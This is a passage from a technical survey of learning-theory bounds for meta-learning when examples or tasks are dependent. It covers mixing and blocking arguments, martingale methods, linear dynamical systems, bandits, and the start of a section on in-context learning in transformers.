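$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\rho^{|i-j|}\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

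so for long series the effective sample size is about $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $n=100$, the formula gives 5.3, and the exact double sum gives 5.8. A hundred such observations therefore estimate the mean about as well as five or six independent ones. The table shows exact values.

| Correlation between neighbours | Effective size of 100 observations | Effective size of 1,000 observations |
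|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 334 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| −0.9 | 1,736 | 18,822 |

The last row shows that dependence can also help. If neighbouring values tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, their errors cancel.

For the coin-toss labels, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours widens the gap between training error and true error from 0.04 to about 0.17. Correlation has a much smaller effect on the average held-back score when there are many tasks. Suppose the error rates of 10,000 tasks average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each task holds back 100 examples. The standard error of the average score is 0.0006 if the losses within a task are independent, 0.0013 if neighbouring losses have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.003 if the losses within a task are all copies of one another.

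The effective sample size depends on what the learner is estimating. Strong dependence makes the mean harder to estimate but makes it easier to estimate the coefficient that links each value to the previous one. In the same series with $\rho=0.9$, 100 observations give a standard error of about 0.04 for this coefficient, compared with 0.10 for an independent series.

### When the order of the examples carries no information

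Within-task independence is a weaker assumption than it seems, because of a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. De Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence always behaves as if someone had first drawn a distribution $P$ at random and then drawn every observation independently from $P$:

$$\Pr(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^nP(z_i)\Big].$$

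This is the two-stage sampling of Section 1, with $P$ as the task and $Q$ as the meta-distribution. Assuming that the order of a task's examples is irrelevant therefore implies within-task independence for some $Q$.

Exchangeable observations can still be dependent. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked 1 and one marked 7. We draw a ball, return it with another ball of the same mark, and repeat. A first draw of 1 raises the chance of a second 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, yet every order of two 1s and one 7 has probability 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, the draws behave like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, here uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the same way, two characters by one writer are dependent unless the reader already knows her handwriting completely.

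Few-shot benchmarks often make their examples exchangeable by design. A program picks a few classes from a large labelled collection, then draws a few images of each class at random, so the order in which people took the photographs no longer matters. The examples are still slightly dependent. If the program always draws five images of each of two classes, for example, nine labels determine the tenth.

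The order of data often matters. A patient's blood sugar at noon depends on its level at 11:55, and shuffling the words of a text destroys its meaning. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, criticise earlier theories of learning from sequences for their rigid assumptions about mixing. They study an ideal Bayesian learner that predicts each observation from the previous ones. Its average extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true parameters, is the information that the observations carry about those parameters, divided by the number of observations $n$.

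If the observations are normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and that mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this extra loss is $\ln(1+n)/(2n)$, or 0.023 for $n=100$. Information accumulates along a sequence even when the observations are dependent, so the same calculation applies to sequences. However, the result assumes an ideal learner with the right prior, and it gives an average over that prior instead of a guarantee for every task.

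Dependence also arises when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner tries it once, stops if the reward is 0, and otherwise tries it once more. The average reward it observes is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Repeating the procedure on many tasks would not remove this bias.

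*PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) proves the first PAC-Bayes bounds for a sequence of bandit tasks, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The learner's choices depend on earlier data from the current task and from previous tasks, so both independence assumptions fail.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Tasks can be dependent even when they all come from the same meta-distribution. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) give the example of predicting the outcomes of chess games, where each game is a task. Two games are dependent if they share a player.

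Their bound describes these relations with a graph that has one vertex per task and an edge between any two dependent tasks. The proof covers the graph with $k_0$ groups of tasks, such that the tasks within each group are independent of one another. Each group has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of the groups that contain a given task add up to 1. The usual argument works for each group, and the proof then takes a weighted average over the groups. If $w$ is the total weight, the task-level term from Pentina and Lampert's earlier bound becomes

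$$\sqrt{\frac wT}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\frac18+\ln\frac2\delta+\ln k_0\right),$$

where $\Pi_0$ and $\Pi_1$ are again the hyperprior and the hyperposterior. For independent tasks, one group is enough, so $w=k_0=1$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The other terms of the bound stay the same. They still require i.i.d. examples within each task.

A tournament in which 20 players all meet once has $T=190$ games. Organisers can arrange them in 19 rounds of ten, with no player appearing twice in a round, so $w=k_0=19$. No cover has a smaller $w$, because the 19 games of any one player all depend on one another. The factor $\sqrt{w/T}$ is therefore the same as for ten independent tasks.

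The 190 tasks in Maurer and colleagues' experiment with handwritten characters in Section 3 were the pairs from a set of 20 characters, so there were as many tasks as games in the tournament. For $\delta=0.05$, the part of the term that does not involve the hyperposterior is 0.28 for 190 independent tasks and 2.1 for the tournament. Pentina and Lampert note that the bound also holds for any subset of tasks fixed in advance, which sometimes gives a better result. Using a single round of ten games lowers the part without the hyperposterior to 1.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

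The same reasoning applies to image benchmarks. A collection with 64 training classes gives about 7.6 million different five-class tasks. Tasks that share a class are dependent, and at most 12 tasks can be chosen so that no two share a class. The smallest possible $w$ is $T/12$, so for this bound the millions of tasks count as no more than 12 independent ones.

Guan and colleagues prove a bound for dependent tasks that uses stability. Let $\beta$ limit the change in loss after replacing one training task, and let $\Delta$ be the largest number of other tasks on which any single task depends. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the transfer risk exceeds the average held-back loss on the training tasks by at most

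$$\beta(\Delta+1)+\Big(2\beta+\frac1T\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\ln(1/\delta)}2}.$$

The number $\Lambda$, called forest complexity, measures how strongly the tasks are linked. It equals $T$ for independent tasks and is at most $4T-3$ if the graph is a tree, such as a chain in which each task depends directly only on the tasks immediately before and after it. For 10,000 tasks and $\delta=0.05$, the term containing $1/T$ is 0.012 for independent tasks and at most 0.024 for a chain. If all the tasks depend on one another, $\Lambda$ can be as large as $T^2$, in which case the bound does not shrink as $T$ grows.

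Guan and colleagues tested this with sine waves of random amplitude $a$ and frequency $b$. For the dependent tasks, they drew half of the training tasks at random and made the other half by replacing $a$ with $-a$ and $b$ with $\pi-b$ in each. Treating each pair as a unit gives $\Lambda\le2T$, so the part of the bound with $1/T$ is larger by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. With the dependent tasks, the gap between training and test error still fell towards zero as the number of tasks grew, but more slowly than with independent tasks, and the test error levelled off at a higher value.

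### Tasks that change over time

In a second setting, Pentina and Lampert let the meta-distribution change between tasks. A fixed prior or representation may then become useless, so the learner chooses a transfer procedure that solves each task with the help of the previous task's sample. The key condition is that each procedure's expected error stays the same over time, even though the tasks change.

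In their illustration, each task is to separate two classes of points in the plane, and both classes rotate by 30 degrees from one task to the next. A procedure rotates the previous sample by some angle and trains a linear classifier on it together with the current sample. The best angle is the same at every step, so the learner can find it by minimising the bound.

The procedure's error on task $t$ depends on tasks $t-1$ and $t$, so neighbouring errors are dependent. The proof separates the even-numbered tasks from the odd-numbered ones, which ensures that no sample occurs twice in the same group. The task-level term is

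$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\tfrac12+\ln(2/\delta)}{\sqrt{T-1}},$$

where $\Pi_0$ and $\Pi_1$ are now distributions over transfer procedures. With $T=101$ and $\delta=0.05$, the part without the KL divergence is 0.42, compared with 0.38 for i.i.d. tasks. The price in the formula is small because the condition of constant expected error carries most of the weight. It would fail if, for example, the picture turned faster and faster.

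### Tasks in an arbitrary sequence

*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* drops the meta-distribution altogether. The tasks arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them, as long as a single representation suits them all. The learner has to reach an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task before it moves on. It proceeds as follows:

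1. It keeps a current representation, which it learned from the first task.
2. For each new task, it fits a head to a small sample and checks whether the resulting error is close enough to the best possible one.
3. If the check fails, it collects a larger sample of the task, stores it, and learns a new representation from all the stored samples together.

The number of failures depends on a quantity called the task-eluder dimension, written $\Xi$. Roughly speaking, it is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which each task can expose a flaw that some representation managed to hide on all the earlier ones. Ignoring logarithms, the total number of examples is at most

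$$\frac{T\,C(\mathcal G)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\Xi^2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(C(\mathcal H)+\Xi\,C(\mathcal G)\big),$$

where $C(\cdot)$ is the logarithm of a covering number. A learner who knew the representation from the start would pay only the first term. The second is the price of learning the representation from an arbitrary sequence, and it does not grow with $T$.

For linear features, $\Xi$ is of order $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, since only about $k$ tasks in a $k$-dimensional subspace can differ substantially from those the learner has already seen. With $d=100$ and $k=5$, the method needs about $dk^3/\varepsilon^2=12{,}500/\varepsilon^2$ extra examples. Learning each task alone takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the method needs fewer examples in total after about 130 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

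In simulations with 10 input dimensions and 50 tasks, the number of updates to the representation was close to $k$ in most cases. For $k=3$, it was three in every run. For $k=8$, it was eight with little or moderate noise but about five with strong noise.

The method gives a guarantee for every task in the sequence, which is stronger than one for the average, but the learner must know the lowest achievable error of each task. Without it, the learner cannot distinguish a noisy task from one that the current representation does not suit. In linear regression, any test that reliably tells the two apart needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. The examples within each task must again be i.i.d.

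### A new task from a different meta-distribution

The new tasks may also differ systematically from the training tasks. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2022), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, give the example of a health app that learns typical ranges of blood pressure and heart rate from the patients of one hospital. Each patient is a task, and most patients have heart or kidney failure. A second hospital then uses the app mainly for gynaecology and fertility patients, who were rare in the training data. The paper's bound on the average gap contains an additional KL divergence between the data that the two environments generate. The theory also allows some training tasks to come from the second hospital.

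*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a similar result for ordinary supervised tasks before turning to reinforcement learning. ("OOD" means "out of distribution".) For losses between 0 and 1, the extra term is $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the new one, per example. More tasks or examples do not reduce this term. Suppose the loss equals the label, which is 1 for half of the training examples and 60% of the new ones. Then $D\approx0.02$ and the extra term is 0.101, just above the true increase of 0.1.

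Liu obtains the divergence per example by dividing the divergence between two complete data sets by $nT$. Dividing by $T$ relies on i.i.d. tasks, and dividing by $n$ on i.i.d. examples. The division by $n$ is correct if each environment contains only one task. With several kinds of task, it has the problem described in Section 4, because the examples of a random task are independent only once the task is fixed.

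For example, suppose a reader with fixed parameters recognises one style of handwriting perfectly and always misreads another, and every character reveals its style. If the difficult style accounts for 10% of the training writers and half of the new ones, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The divergence between the samples of a random old writer and a random new one is 0.37, however many characters each supplies. If the bound divides this divergence by the 100 characters per writer, its extra term is 0.043, far below the actual increase of 0.4. Without the division, the term is 0.43, which is large enough to cover the increase.

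Another weakness of the KL divergence is that it is infinite if the training tasks can produce examples that never occur in the new tasks. Jose and Simeone, who study how much tasks from a single environment differ from one another, also state their bounds with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds $\ln 2$.

The infinite case is common in practice, because developers often train on a broad range of tasks and then use the result on a narrow part of that range. For this case, Liu replaces the divergence with information about coin tosses, like that in Hellström and Durisi's bounds. This removes the permanent extra term. The new bound sums a contribution from every training task but divides only by the number of training tasks in the narrow part, so adding unrelated training tasks can make the guarantee worse.

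## 2021 to 2026: bounds for tasks whose data are trajectories

Suppose a factory records the motion of 100 robots of the same model. Each robot is a task, because wear and load make its motion slightly different, and its data are a trajectory, a single sequence of states. A common model of such data is the linear dynamical system

$$x_{i+1}=A_tx_i+w_{i+1},$$

where $x_i$ lists the $d$ numbers that describe the robot at step $i$, $A_t$ is the $d\times d$ transition matrix of task $t$, and $w_{i+1}$ is noise. Each pair $(x_i,x_{i+1})$ serves as a labelled example. The examples depend on one another, since the label of one is the input of the next.

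The input distribution also differs between tasks. With $d=1$ and noise of variance 1, the long-run variance of the states is $1/(1-A_t^2)$, which is 1.3 for $A_t=0.5$ and 5.3 for $A_t=0.9$. Theorems that assume the same input distribution in every task therefore don't apply.

### Mixing and blocking

One approach measures how quickly a sequence forgets its past. Let $\nu$ be the stationary distribution, to which the states settle in the long run. The β-mixing coefficient at lag $j$ is

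$$\beta(j)=\sup_i\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\Pr(x_{i+j}\in\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)-\nu\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where the total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The coefficient is 0 for independent draws from $\nu$. For a Gaussian series whose neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, it is roughly $0.32\cdot0.9^j$ at long lags. Proofs usually assume geometric mixing, $\beta(j)\le\Gamma\mu^j$ with $\mu<1$.

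The blocking argument, which Bin Yu developed for mixing sequences in 1994, turns such a sequence into independent data at a small cost. Take 1,000 observations with $\beta(j)\le0.9^j$:

1. Cut the sequence into nine blocks of 110 observations and drop the last ten.
2. Put the first observation of every block into one group, the second into another, and so on. This gives 110 groups of nine observations, and the members of a group are 110 steps apart.
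3. Replace each group with nine independent draws from $\nu$. Each of the eight gaps in a group changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(110)\approx0.0000093$, so the replacements in all 110 groups add at most 0.008 to the failure probability.
4. Apply a theorem for i.i.d. data to each group. The average over the sequence is the average of the group averages, so it cannot deviate from the truth by more than the worst group does.

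The block length is $\ln(\Gamma n/\delta)/\ln(1/\mu)$, often called the mixing time, and equals 109 for $\delta=0.01$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap for one group of nine observations to 0.45 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.043 for 1,000 independent observations. A bound that covers all the groups at once is looser.

Blocking therefore wastes data. The effective sample size for the mean of a series with this correlation is about 53, but the proof uses only nine observations at a time because it requires gaps long enough to remove almost all dependence. With $\mu=0.99$, the blocks would need about 1,150 steps, more than the whole series. A random walk, where $A_t=1$, has no stationary distribution, so blocking cannot handle it.

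### Using only the unpredictability of the noise

A different approach leaves the dependence among the states alone and assumes only that the next noise term is unpredictable, so that its expected value is zero given everything observed so far. Such noise is called a martingale difference sequence. For $d=1$, the least-squares estimate of $A_t$ has the error

$$\hat A_t-A_t=\frac{\sum_i x_iw_{i+1}}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

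The variance of the numerator contains the cross terms $\mathbb E[x_iw_{i+1}x_jw_{j+1}]$. For $i<j$, everything except $w_{j+1}$ is known at step $j$, so the term is zero. The variances therefore add, as they would for independent inputs, and the standard error is about $\sqrt{(1-A_t^2)/n}$. This is why strong dependence makes the coefficient easier to estimate, as in the previous section.

Bounds that hold with high probability need an exponential moment, which the proofs for independent data factor into $n$ terms. The martingale version builds the product one step at a time. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then for any number $u$

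$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{u\,x_iw_{i+1}}{\sigma}-\frac{u^2x_i^2}2\Big)\Big)\le1,$$

because each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past.

The method controls the noise, but its theorems hold only above a minimum trajectory length, called the burn-in, because the trajectory must be long enough to visit every direction. The method also requires the model to be correct. If the robot's true motion is not linear, the part that a linear model misses is predictable from the past, and the cross terms no longer vanish.

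### Learning many linear systems together

The martingale approach carries over to many systems at once. Modi, Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Learning of Linear Time-Invariant Dynamical Systems*, assume that every transition matrix is a combination of the same $k$ unknown matrices,

$$A_t=\sum_{j=1}^k\alpha_{tj}W_j,$$

with $k$ coefficients of its own. Their estimator minimises the total squared one-step prediction error over all $T$ systems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average over the systems of $\|\hat A_t-A_t\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared errors in all the entries, is at most of order

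$$\frac{c^2}{\lambda}\left(\frac{k\ln\kappa}{n}+\frac{d^2k\,\ln(\kappa dn/\delta)}{nT}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance in its weakest direction and $c^2$ bounds the size of the noise. The factor $\kappa$ is the ratio between the proof's upper and lower limits on how much the states vary in different directions. Each system pays for its $k$ coefficients, and all of them share the cost of the $d^2k$ numbers in the matrices $W_j$, which is again the form of Baxter's $a+b/T$ law. Learning each system separately gives an error of order $d^2/n$.

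The table evaluates these rates for $d=25$, $k=10$ and $n=200$, without constants and logarithms and with $c^2/\lambda=1$.

| Number of systems | Separate learning | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.21 |

Joint learning starts to help once there are more systems than shared matrices. Modi and colleagues simulated two groups of systems of this size, one with all eigenvalues below 0.9 in magnitude and the other with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 in every system. The joint estimator outperformed separate learning in both groups. Blocking cannot handle the second group, but the theorem allows eigenvalues of magnitude up to $1+O(1/n)$.

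Dependence still weakens the bound through $\ln\kappa$. In some systems, each coordinate drives the next, and the size of the states can grow exponentially with the length of this chain. If the chain runs through all $d$ coordinates, $\ln\kappa$ is of order $d$, and joint learning helps only if $k\le d$ and $T\ge kd$, which means at least 250 systems in the example. Independent inputs require no such condition.

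The method is also sensitive to systems that deviate slightly from the shared model. Deviations $D_t$ add about $\kappa$ times the average of $\|D_t\|_F^2$ to the bound. For stable systems $\kappa$ does not grow with $n$, but for an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 it grows like a power of $n$, because small model errors accumulate over time. In the simulations, the joint estimator did worse than separate learning when every system deviated. It improved when the share of deviating systems fell as more systems were added, reaching about 27% or 7% at 200 systems.

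The guarantee covers only the systems in the training data, so it needs no meta-distribution. But pooling requires the noise in different systems to be unrelated, since $T$ copies of one trajectory contain no more information than one. Modi and colleagues list economic indicators of US states as one application, and a national recession affects all states at once. Suppose 50 one-dimensional systems have the same coefficient, and the noise terms of any two have a correlation of 0.5 at each step. Their states then also have a correlation of 0.5, so the products $x_iw_{i+1}$ have a correlation of 0.25, and pooling the 50 systems helps about as much as pooling four independent ones.

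### Why the usual algorithm fails on such data

Modi and colleagues assume that a computer can find the best joint fit, which is a non-convex problem. Zhang, Toso and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data*, study a practical algorithm for the model

$$y=F_tB^\top x+w,$$

where $B$ is the shared $d\times k$ matrix of earlier sections and the head $F_t$ is now a matrix, because the label $y$ has $q$ components. In a linear dynamical system, the label is the next state.

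The starting algorithm is a variant of the alternating minimisation in Section 6. Each task computes a gradient for the features instead of refitting them, and the algorithm averages these gradients over tasks. The earlier analysis assumed noiseless labels and isotropic inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance). Without these assumptions, two errors appear that do not average out over tasks.

The first arises because the same noise enters both the head and the gradient. Suppose a task has a true feature $z$ and an irrelevant input $u$, each with variance 1 and with correlation 0.5, and the true head is 1. The fitted head is slightly too large when the noise correlates positively with $z$ in the sample, and because $u$ is correlated with $z$, the noise then tends to correlate positively with $u$ too. The gradient's noise term therefore pulls the features towards $u$ with an expected strength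 of $0.5\sigma^2/n$, or 0.005 for $\sigma=1$ and $n=100$. The random part of the pull shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and falls to 0.005 at 400 tasks, beyond which the bias is larger.

The second error arises even without noise. When inputs are correlated, a wrong head creates a gradient in directions that the true features do not use. Rescaling the inputs to make them uncorrelated would solve this if all tasks had the same input distribution. If the distributions differed, each task would need its own rescaling, and the tasks would no longer share a subspace.

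The corrected algorithm, De-bias & Feature-Whiten (DFW), fits each head on one part of a task's data and computes the gradient on an independent part. It then multiplies each task's gradient by the inverse of that task's sample covariance matrix, which undoes the distortion within the gradient while leaving the shared features alone. Each round changes the subspace error from $\sin\theta$ to at most

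$$r\sin\theta+C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\tau d}{nT}}$$

up to logarithms, where $r<1$ depends on task diversity, $\tau$ is the mixing time, and $n$ counts the examples per task in that round's gradient step. After enough rounds on separate batches, the squared subspace error is of order $\tau\sigma^2dk/(nT)$, and a new task with $m$ examples adds about $\sigma^2qk/m$ for its head.

Apart from $\tau$, this is the rate for independent data. But $\tau$ multiplies the leading term, so with the numbers from the blocking example, 1,000 observations per task again count as about nine. The gradient step also needs at least about $\tau d$ observations per task, or 5,500 for $d=50$. The starting subspace must have $\sin\theta\le0.01$ even in the best case. Zhang, Toso and colleagues give no method for finding such a subspace, though their experiments suggest that starting this close is often unnecessary.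 They assume that the trajectories of different tasks are independent and that the heads cover all $k$ directions.

In the first experiment, the inputs were independent but mildly correlated across coordinates, with $d=q=50$, $k=7$ and 100 fresh examples per task in each round. With 25 tasks, the original algorithm stalled at a large error, while DFW came close to the true subspace. When a small neural network replaced the linear features, the original algorithm eventually reached a good solution but needed almost a hundred times as many rounds as DFW. In the second experiment, the tasks were linear systems with 25 state coordinates, two control inputs and trajectories of 100 steps. DFW improved with more tasks even though the data were dependent, while the original algorithm again levelled off too early.

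### Nonlinear features, with dependence only in the burn-in

The factor $\tau$ in the leading term is avoidable. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, prove a bound for any class $\mathcal H$ of representations with linear heads, where the inputs may differ between tasks and depend on one another within a task. With $m=n$, their condition on the sample size and the resulting bound on the excess risk of the new task are, in orders of magnitude,

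$$n\ge C_{\mathrm{mix}}\Big(qk+\frac{C(\mathcal H)}T\Big),\qquad C_{\mathrm{div}}\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{C(\mathcal H)}{nT}+\frac{qk}n\Big).$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{mix}}$ measures the dependence and $C_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures how well the training tasks prepare for the new one. Suppose $C_{\mathrm{mix}}=100$, $C(\mathcal H)=10{,}000$, $k=5$, $q=1$ and $T=1{,}000$. Each task then needs at least 1,500 observations. With 2,000, the expression in brackets is 0.0075, the same as for independent data. If $C_{\mathrm{mix}}$ multiplied the leading term, the value would be 0.75.

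The error on the training inputs depends on how well the model can fit the noise. A martingale argument controls this without any loss from dependence between observations. Dependence matters only when the proof moves from the training inputs to fresh ones. That step only needs the average squared error on the sample to match its true value up to a constant factor, and a limited number of nearly independent observations is enough for this. Once there are enough, a longer sequence improves the noise term at the full rate.

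The condition also improves on earlier theorems for linear features, which needed at least on the order of $d$ examples per task when the inputs differed between tasks. The number needed per task here approaches $C_{\mathrm{mix}}qk$ as the number of tasks grows.

The theorem assumes φ-mixing, which is much stronger than β-mixing because it measures dependence on the worst possible past instead of averaging over pasts. A Gaussian series with correlation 0.9 between neighbours is β-mixing but, under the usual definition, not φ-mixing, because the effect of a sufficiently extreme state can take arbitrarily long to fade. Zhang, Lee and colleagues also assume that one representation suits all tasks exactly, that the noise is unpredictable, and that the learner finds the best fit. They allow dependence only within tasks.

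### A new system from a short trajectory

The bounds of Modi and colleagues do not cover a robot that was not in the training data. Huang and Michailidis address this case in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*. They model the transition matrices as i.i.d. draws from a Gaussian distribution and learn its mean and covariance from the training systems. This distribution is the prior $\pi$ for a new system, and Bayes' rule combines it with a short calibration trajectory to give a posterior $\rho$ in closed form.

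Their PAC-Bayes bound replaces the factored exponential moment with a martingale. Let $\bar R(\rho)$ be the average, over the $n$ steps, of the expected loss at each step given the past, and let $\hat R(\rho)$ be the average loss that actually occurs. For a prior fixed without looking at the trajectory and any $c$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\bar R(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{cn}+\frac{cv}2,$$

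where $v$ limits how strongly the loss at one step can fluctuate. For $n=100$, $v=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the best choice of $c$ makes the gap 0.68 if the KL divergence is 20 and 0.40 if it is 5, so a better prior gives a better guarantee without any blocking.

The assumption about $v$ is demanding because, with Gaussian noise and the squared loss, the fluctuations grow with the prediction error of the candidate matrix. No finite $v$ covers every matrix in the support of a Gaussian posterior, so the theorem strictly needs bounded candidate matrices and bounded states.

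When the bound concerns steps after the calibration period, $\hat R(\rho)$ is the loss on those later steps, so a user can compute the bound only after observing them. Huang and Michailidis show that this limitation is partly inherent. Two transition matrices that agree on all the directions visited during calibration produce the same calibration data, but they may predict different later states. With fewer than $d$ calibration steps, the next state almost surely has a component in an unvisited direction, and only the prior provides information about that component. Their theory does not bound how the prior improves as the number of training systems grows, which a bound on the transfer risk would need. In simulations, going from 5 to 100 training systems reduced the error in the transition matrix by about 90%.

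In experiments with 100 training systems and trajectories of 25 steps, the new method's advantage depended on the error measure. For stable systems with $d=50$, its squared error in the transition matrix was 0.21, compared with 0.84 for least squares on the new system alone and 0.67 for ridge regression towards the average training system. The number of calibration steps chosen by validation averaged only 1.35, so most of this accuracy must have come from the prior. But the five-step forecast errors were practically equal, at 0.0257 for the new method and 0.0258 for the other two.

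For unstable systems with $d=10$, ridge regression towards the average had a smaller matrix error than the other method (0.007 against 0.139) but a much larger forecast error (about 21,900 against 58). This is because repeated multiplication magnifies a small error in an unstable direction. The theoretical bounds were far above the measured forecast errors. For stable systems with $d=50$, for example, the bound was 17.7 and the measured error was 0.0257.

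Huang and Michailidis also used brain scans, with 200 regions per scan and 141 training tasks. Their method had the lowest mean forecast error, 123.7 against 125.9 for the next best, but the standard deviation across the 14 test tasks was about 207. The tasks were overlapping windows cut from longer recordings, so they were not the independent draws from a meta-distribution that the theory assumes.

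### When only the experiments use trajectories

Some recent work tests its methods on trajectories but proves its theorem for independent data. Chemlal and colleagues, whose shared features for conditional distributions appeared in Section 3, bound the average squared error on the training tasks, beyond the best error that the model class allows, by about

$$\frac{\sqrt k\,C}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac k{\sqrt n},$$

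where $C$ measures the complexity of the two shared sets of features. The proof requires $n$ i.i.d. pairs of present and future states in each task, and independent data sets across tasks. A second result extends the guarantee to new tasks if the training tasks use every shared feature and cover the region where the new task's inputs lie. That step is pure algebra and needs no independence, so a version for trajectories would only have to replace the first.

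The gap between theorem and experiment is wide in one of their tests, which simulates a particle in an energy landscape with three wells. The particle rarely jumps between wells, so a trajectory of many thousands of steps may contain little information about the jumps. Chemlal and colleagues learned the features from 750 such landscapes with 80,000 steps each and tested them on 150 new ones. The table gives the mean error of the estimated dynamics.

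| Steps observed in the new landscape | Shared features | Learning the new landscape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.261 | 0.297 |
| 20,000 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| 80,000 | 0.075 | 0.115 |

With 40,000 steps, the shared features had an error of 0.099, lower than separate learning achieved with 80,000. In a test on simulated plasma turbulence, the method was trained on 320 trajectories and then used the estimated dynamics of 80 new ones to recover two physical parameters. From 256 frames, it explained 94% of the variance of one parameter but only 23% of the other. With all 4,093 frames, it explained 99% and 93%.

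### Data that the learner chooses

In a bandit problem, the learner's own choices create the dependence. The previous section described a learner that tries an action once and repeats it only after a reward of 1. Its observed average reward is 0.375 in expectation, although the true average is 0.5. The errors, each a reward minus 0.5, sum to $-0.5$ with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the expected sum is zero, as the martingale property implies. The bias appears only when the sum is divided by the number of tries, which depends on the rewards. Martingale inequalities bound the sum, and the bound is then adjusted for the random number of tries.

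Estimating what a different learner would have earned is harder. If the learner chooses a given action with probability $p$ at some step, we can record the reward divided by $p$ when it takes that action and 0 when it takes another. Each recorded value then has the right expected value given the past, so the errors again form a martingale difference sequence. But the values can be as large as $1/p$. If $p=0.01$ at every step, the learner tries the action only about ten times in 1,000 steps, so the estimate is about as uncertain as an average of ten rewards.

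*PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a PAC-Bayesian lower bound on the average reward that a given bandit algorithm would earn on a new task if it started from a learned prior. Another option is to score each task as a whole, as in the previous section. This works because a fixed algorithm's total rewards on i.i.d. tasks are i.i.d. however it chooses its actions. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, 1,000 tasks are enough to compare 100 candidate priors to within 0.064 at 95% confidence. However, every candidate must be run on the tasks, because the data collected with one candidate do not show what another would have earned.

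In a decision process, an action also changes the next state, as when a controller steers a robot. The martingale argument still covers the noise, since the controller chooses each action before the next noise term arrives. The mixing assumption is harder to justify, because a learner that keeps improving its controller keeps changing the distribution of its states, so there may be no stationary distribution for them to approach. Zhang, Lee and colleagues expect their bounds to extend to contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information before each choice, and to nonlinear system identification. They note that earlier bounds for representations shared across decision processes assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a fresh next state for any chosen state and action. Such a simulator supplies independent examples, so those bounds do not apply to a robot that has to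 learn from its own trajectory.

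## 2023 to 2026: transformers trained on many sequences

The methods described so far fit something, such as a head, a transition matrix or a posterior, to a new task's examples. A large sequence model can skip that step through in-context learning. The user gives the model a prompt containing the new task's labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, and the model predicts the missing label without changing its weights. The model is usually a transformer, a neural network that uses attention to compute weighted averages of information from different positions in a sequence.

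The two-stage sampling of Section 1 fits this setting closely. Each training sequence is one task drawn from $Q$, followed by $n$ examples from that task, and the model is trained to predict each label from the examples before it. The model therefore learns a learning algorithm, a map from samples to predictors, and its expected loss on the next example of a new sequence is a transfer risk. Because the model predicts each label before seeing it, the held-out argument of Section 8 applies and gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ for a fixed model, even if the examples within a sequence are dependent.

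### Two starting points

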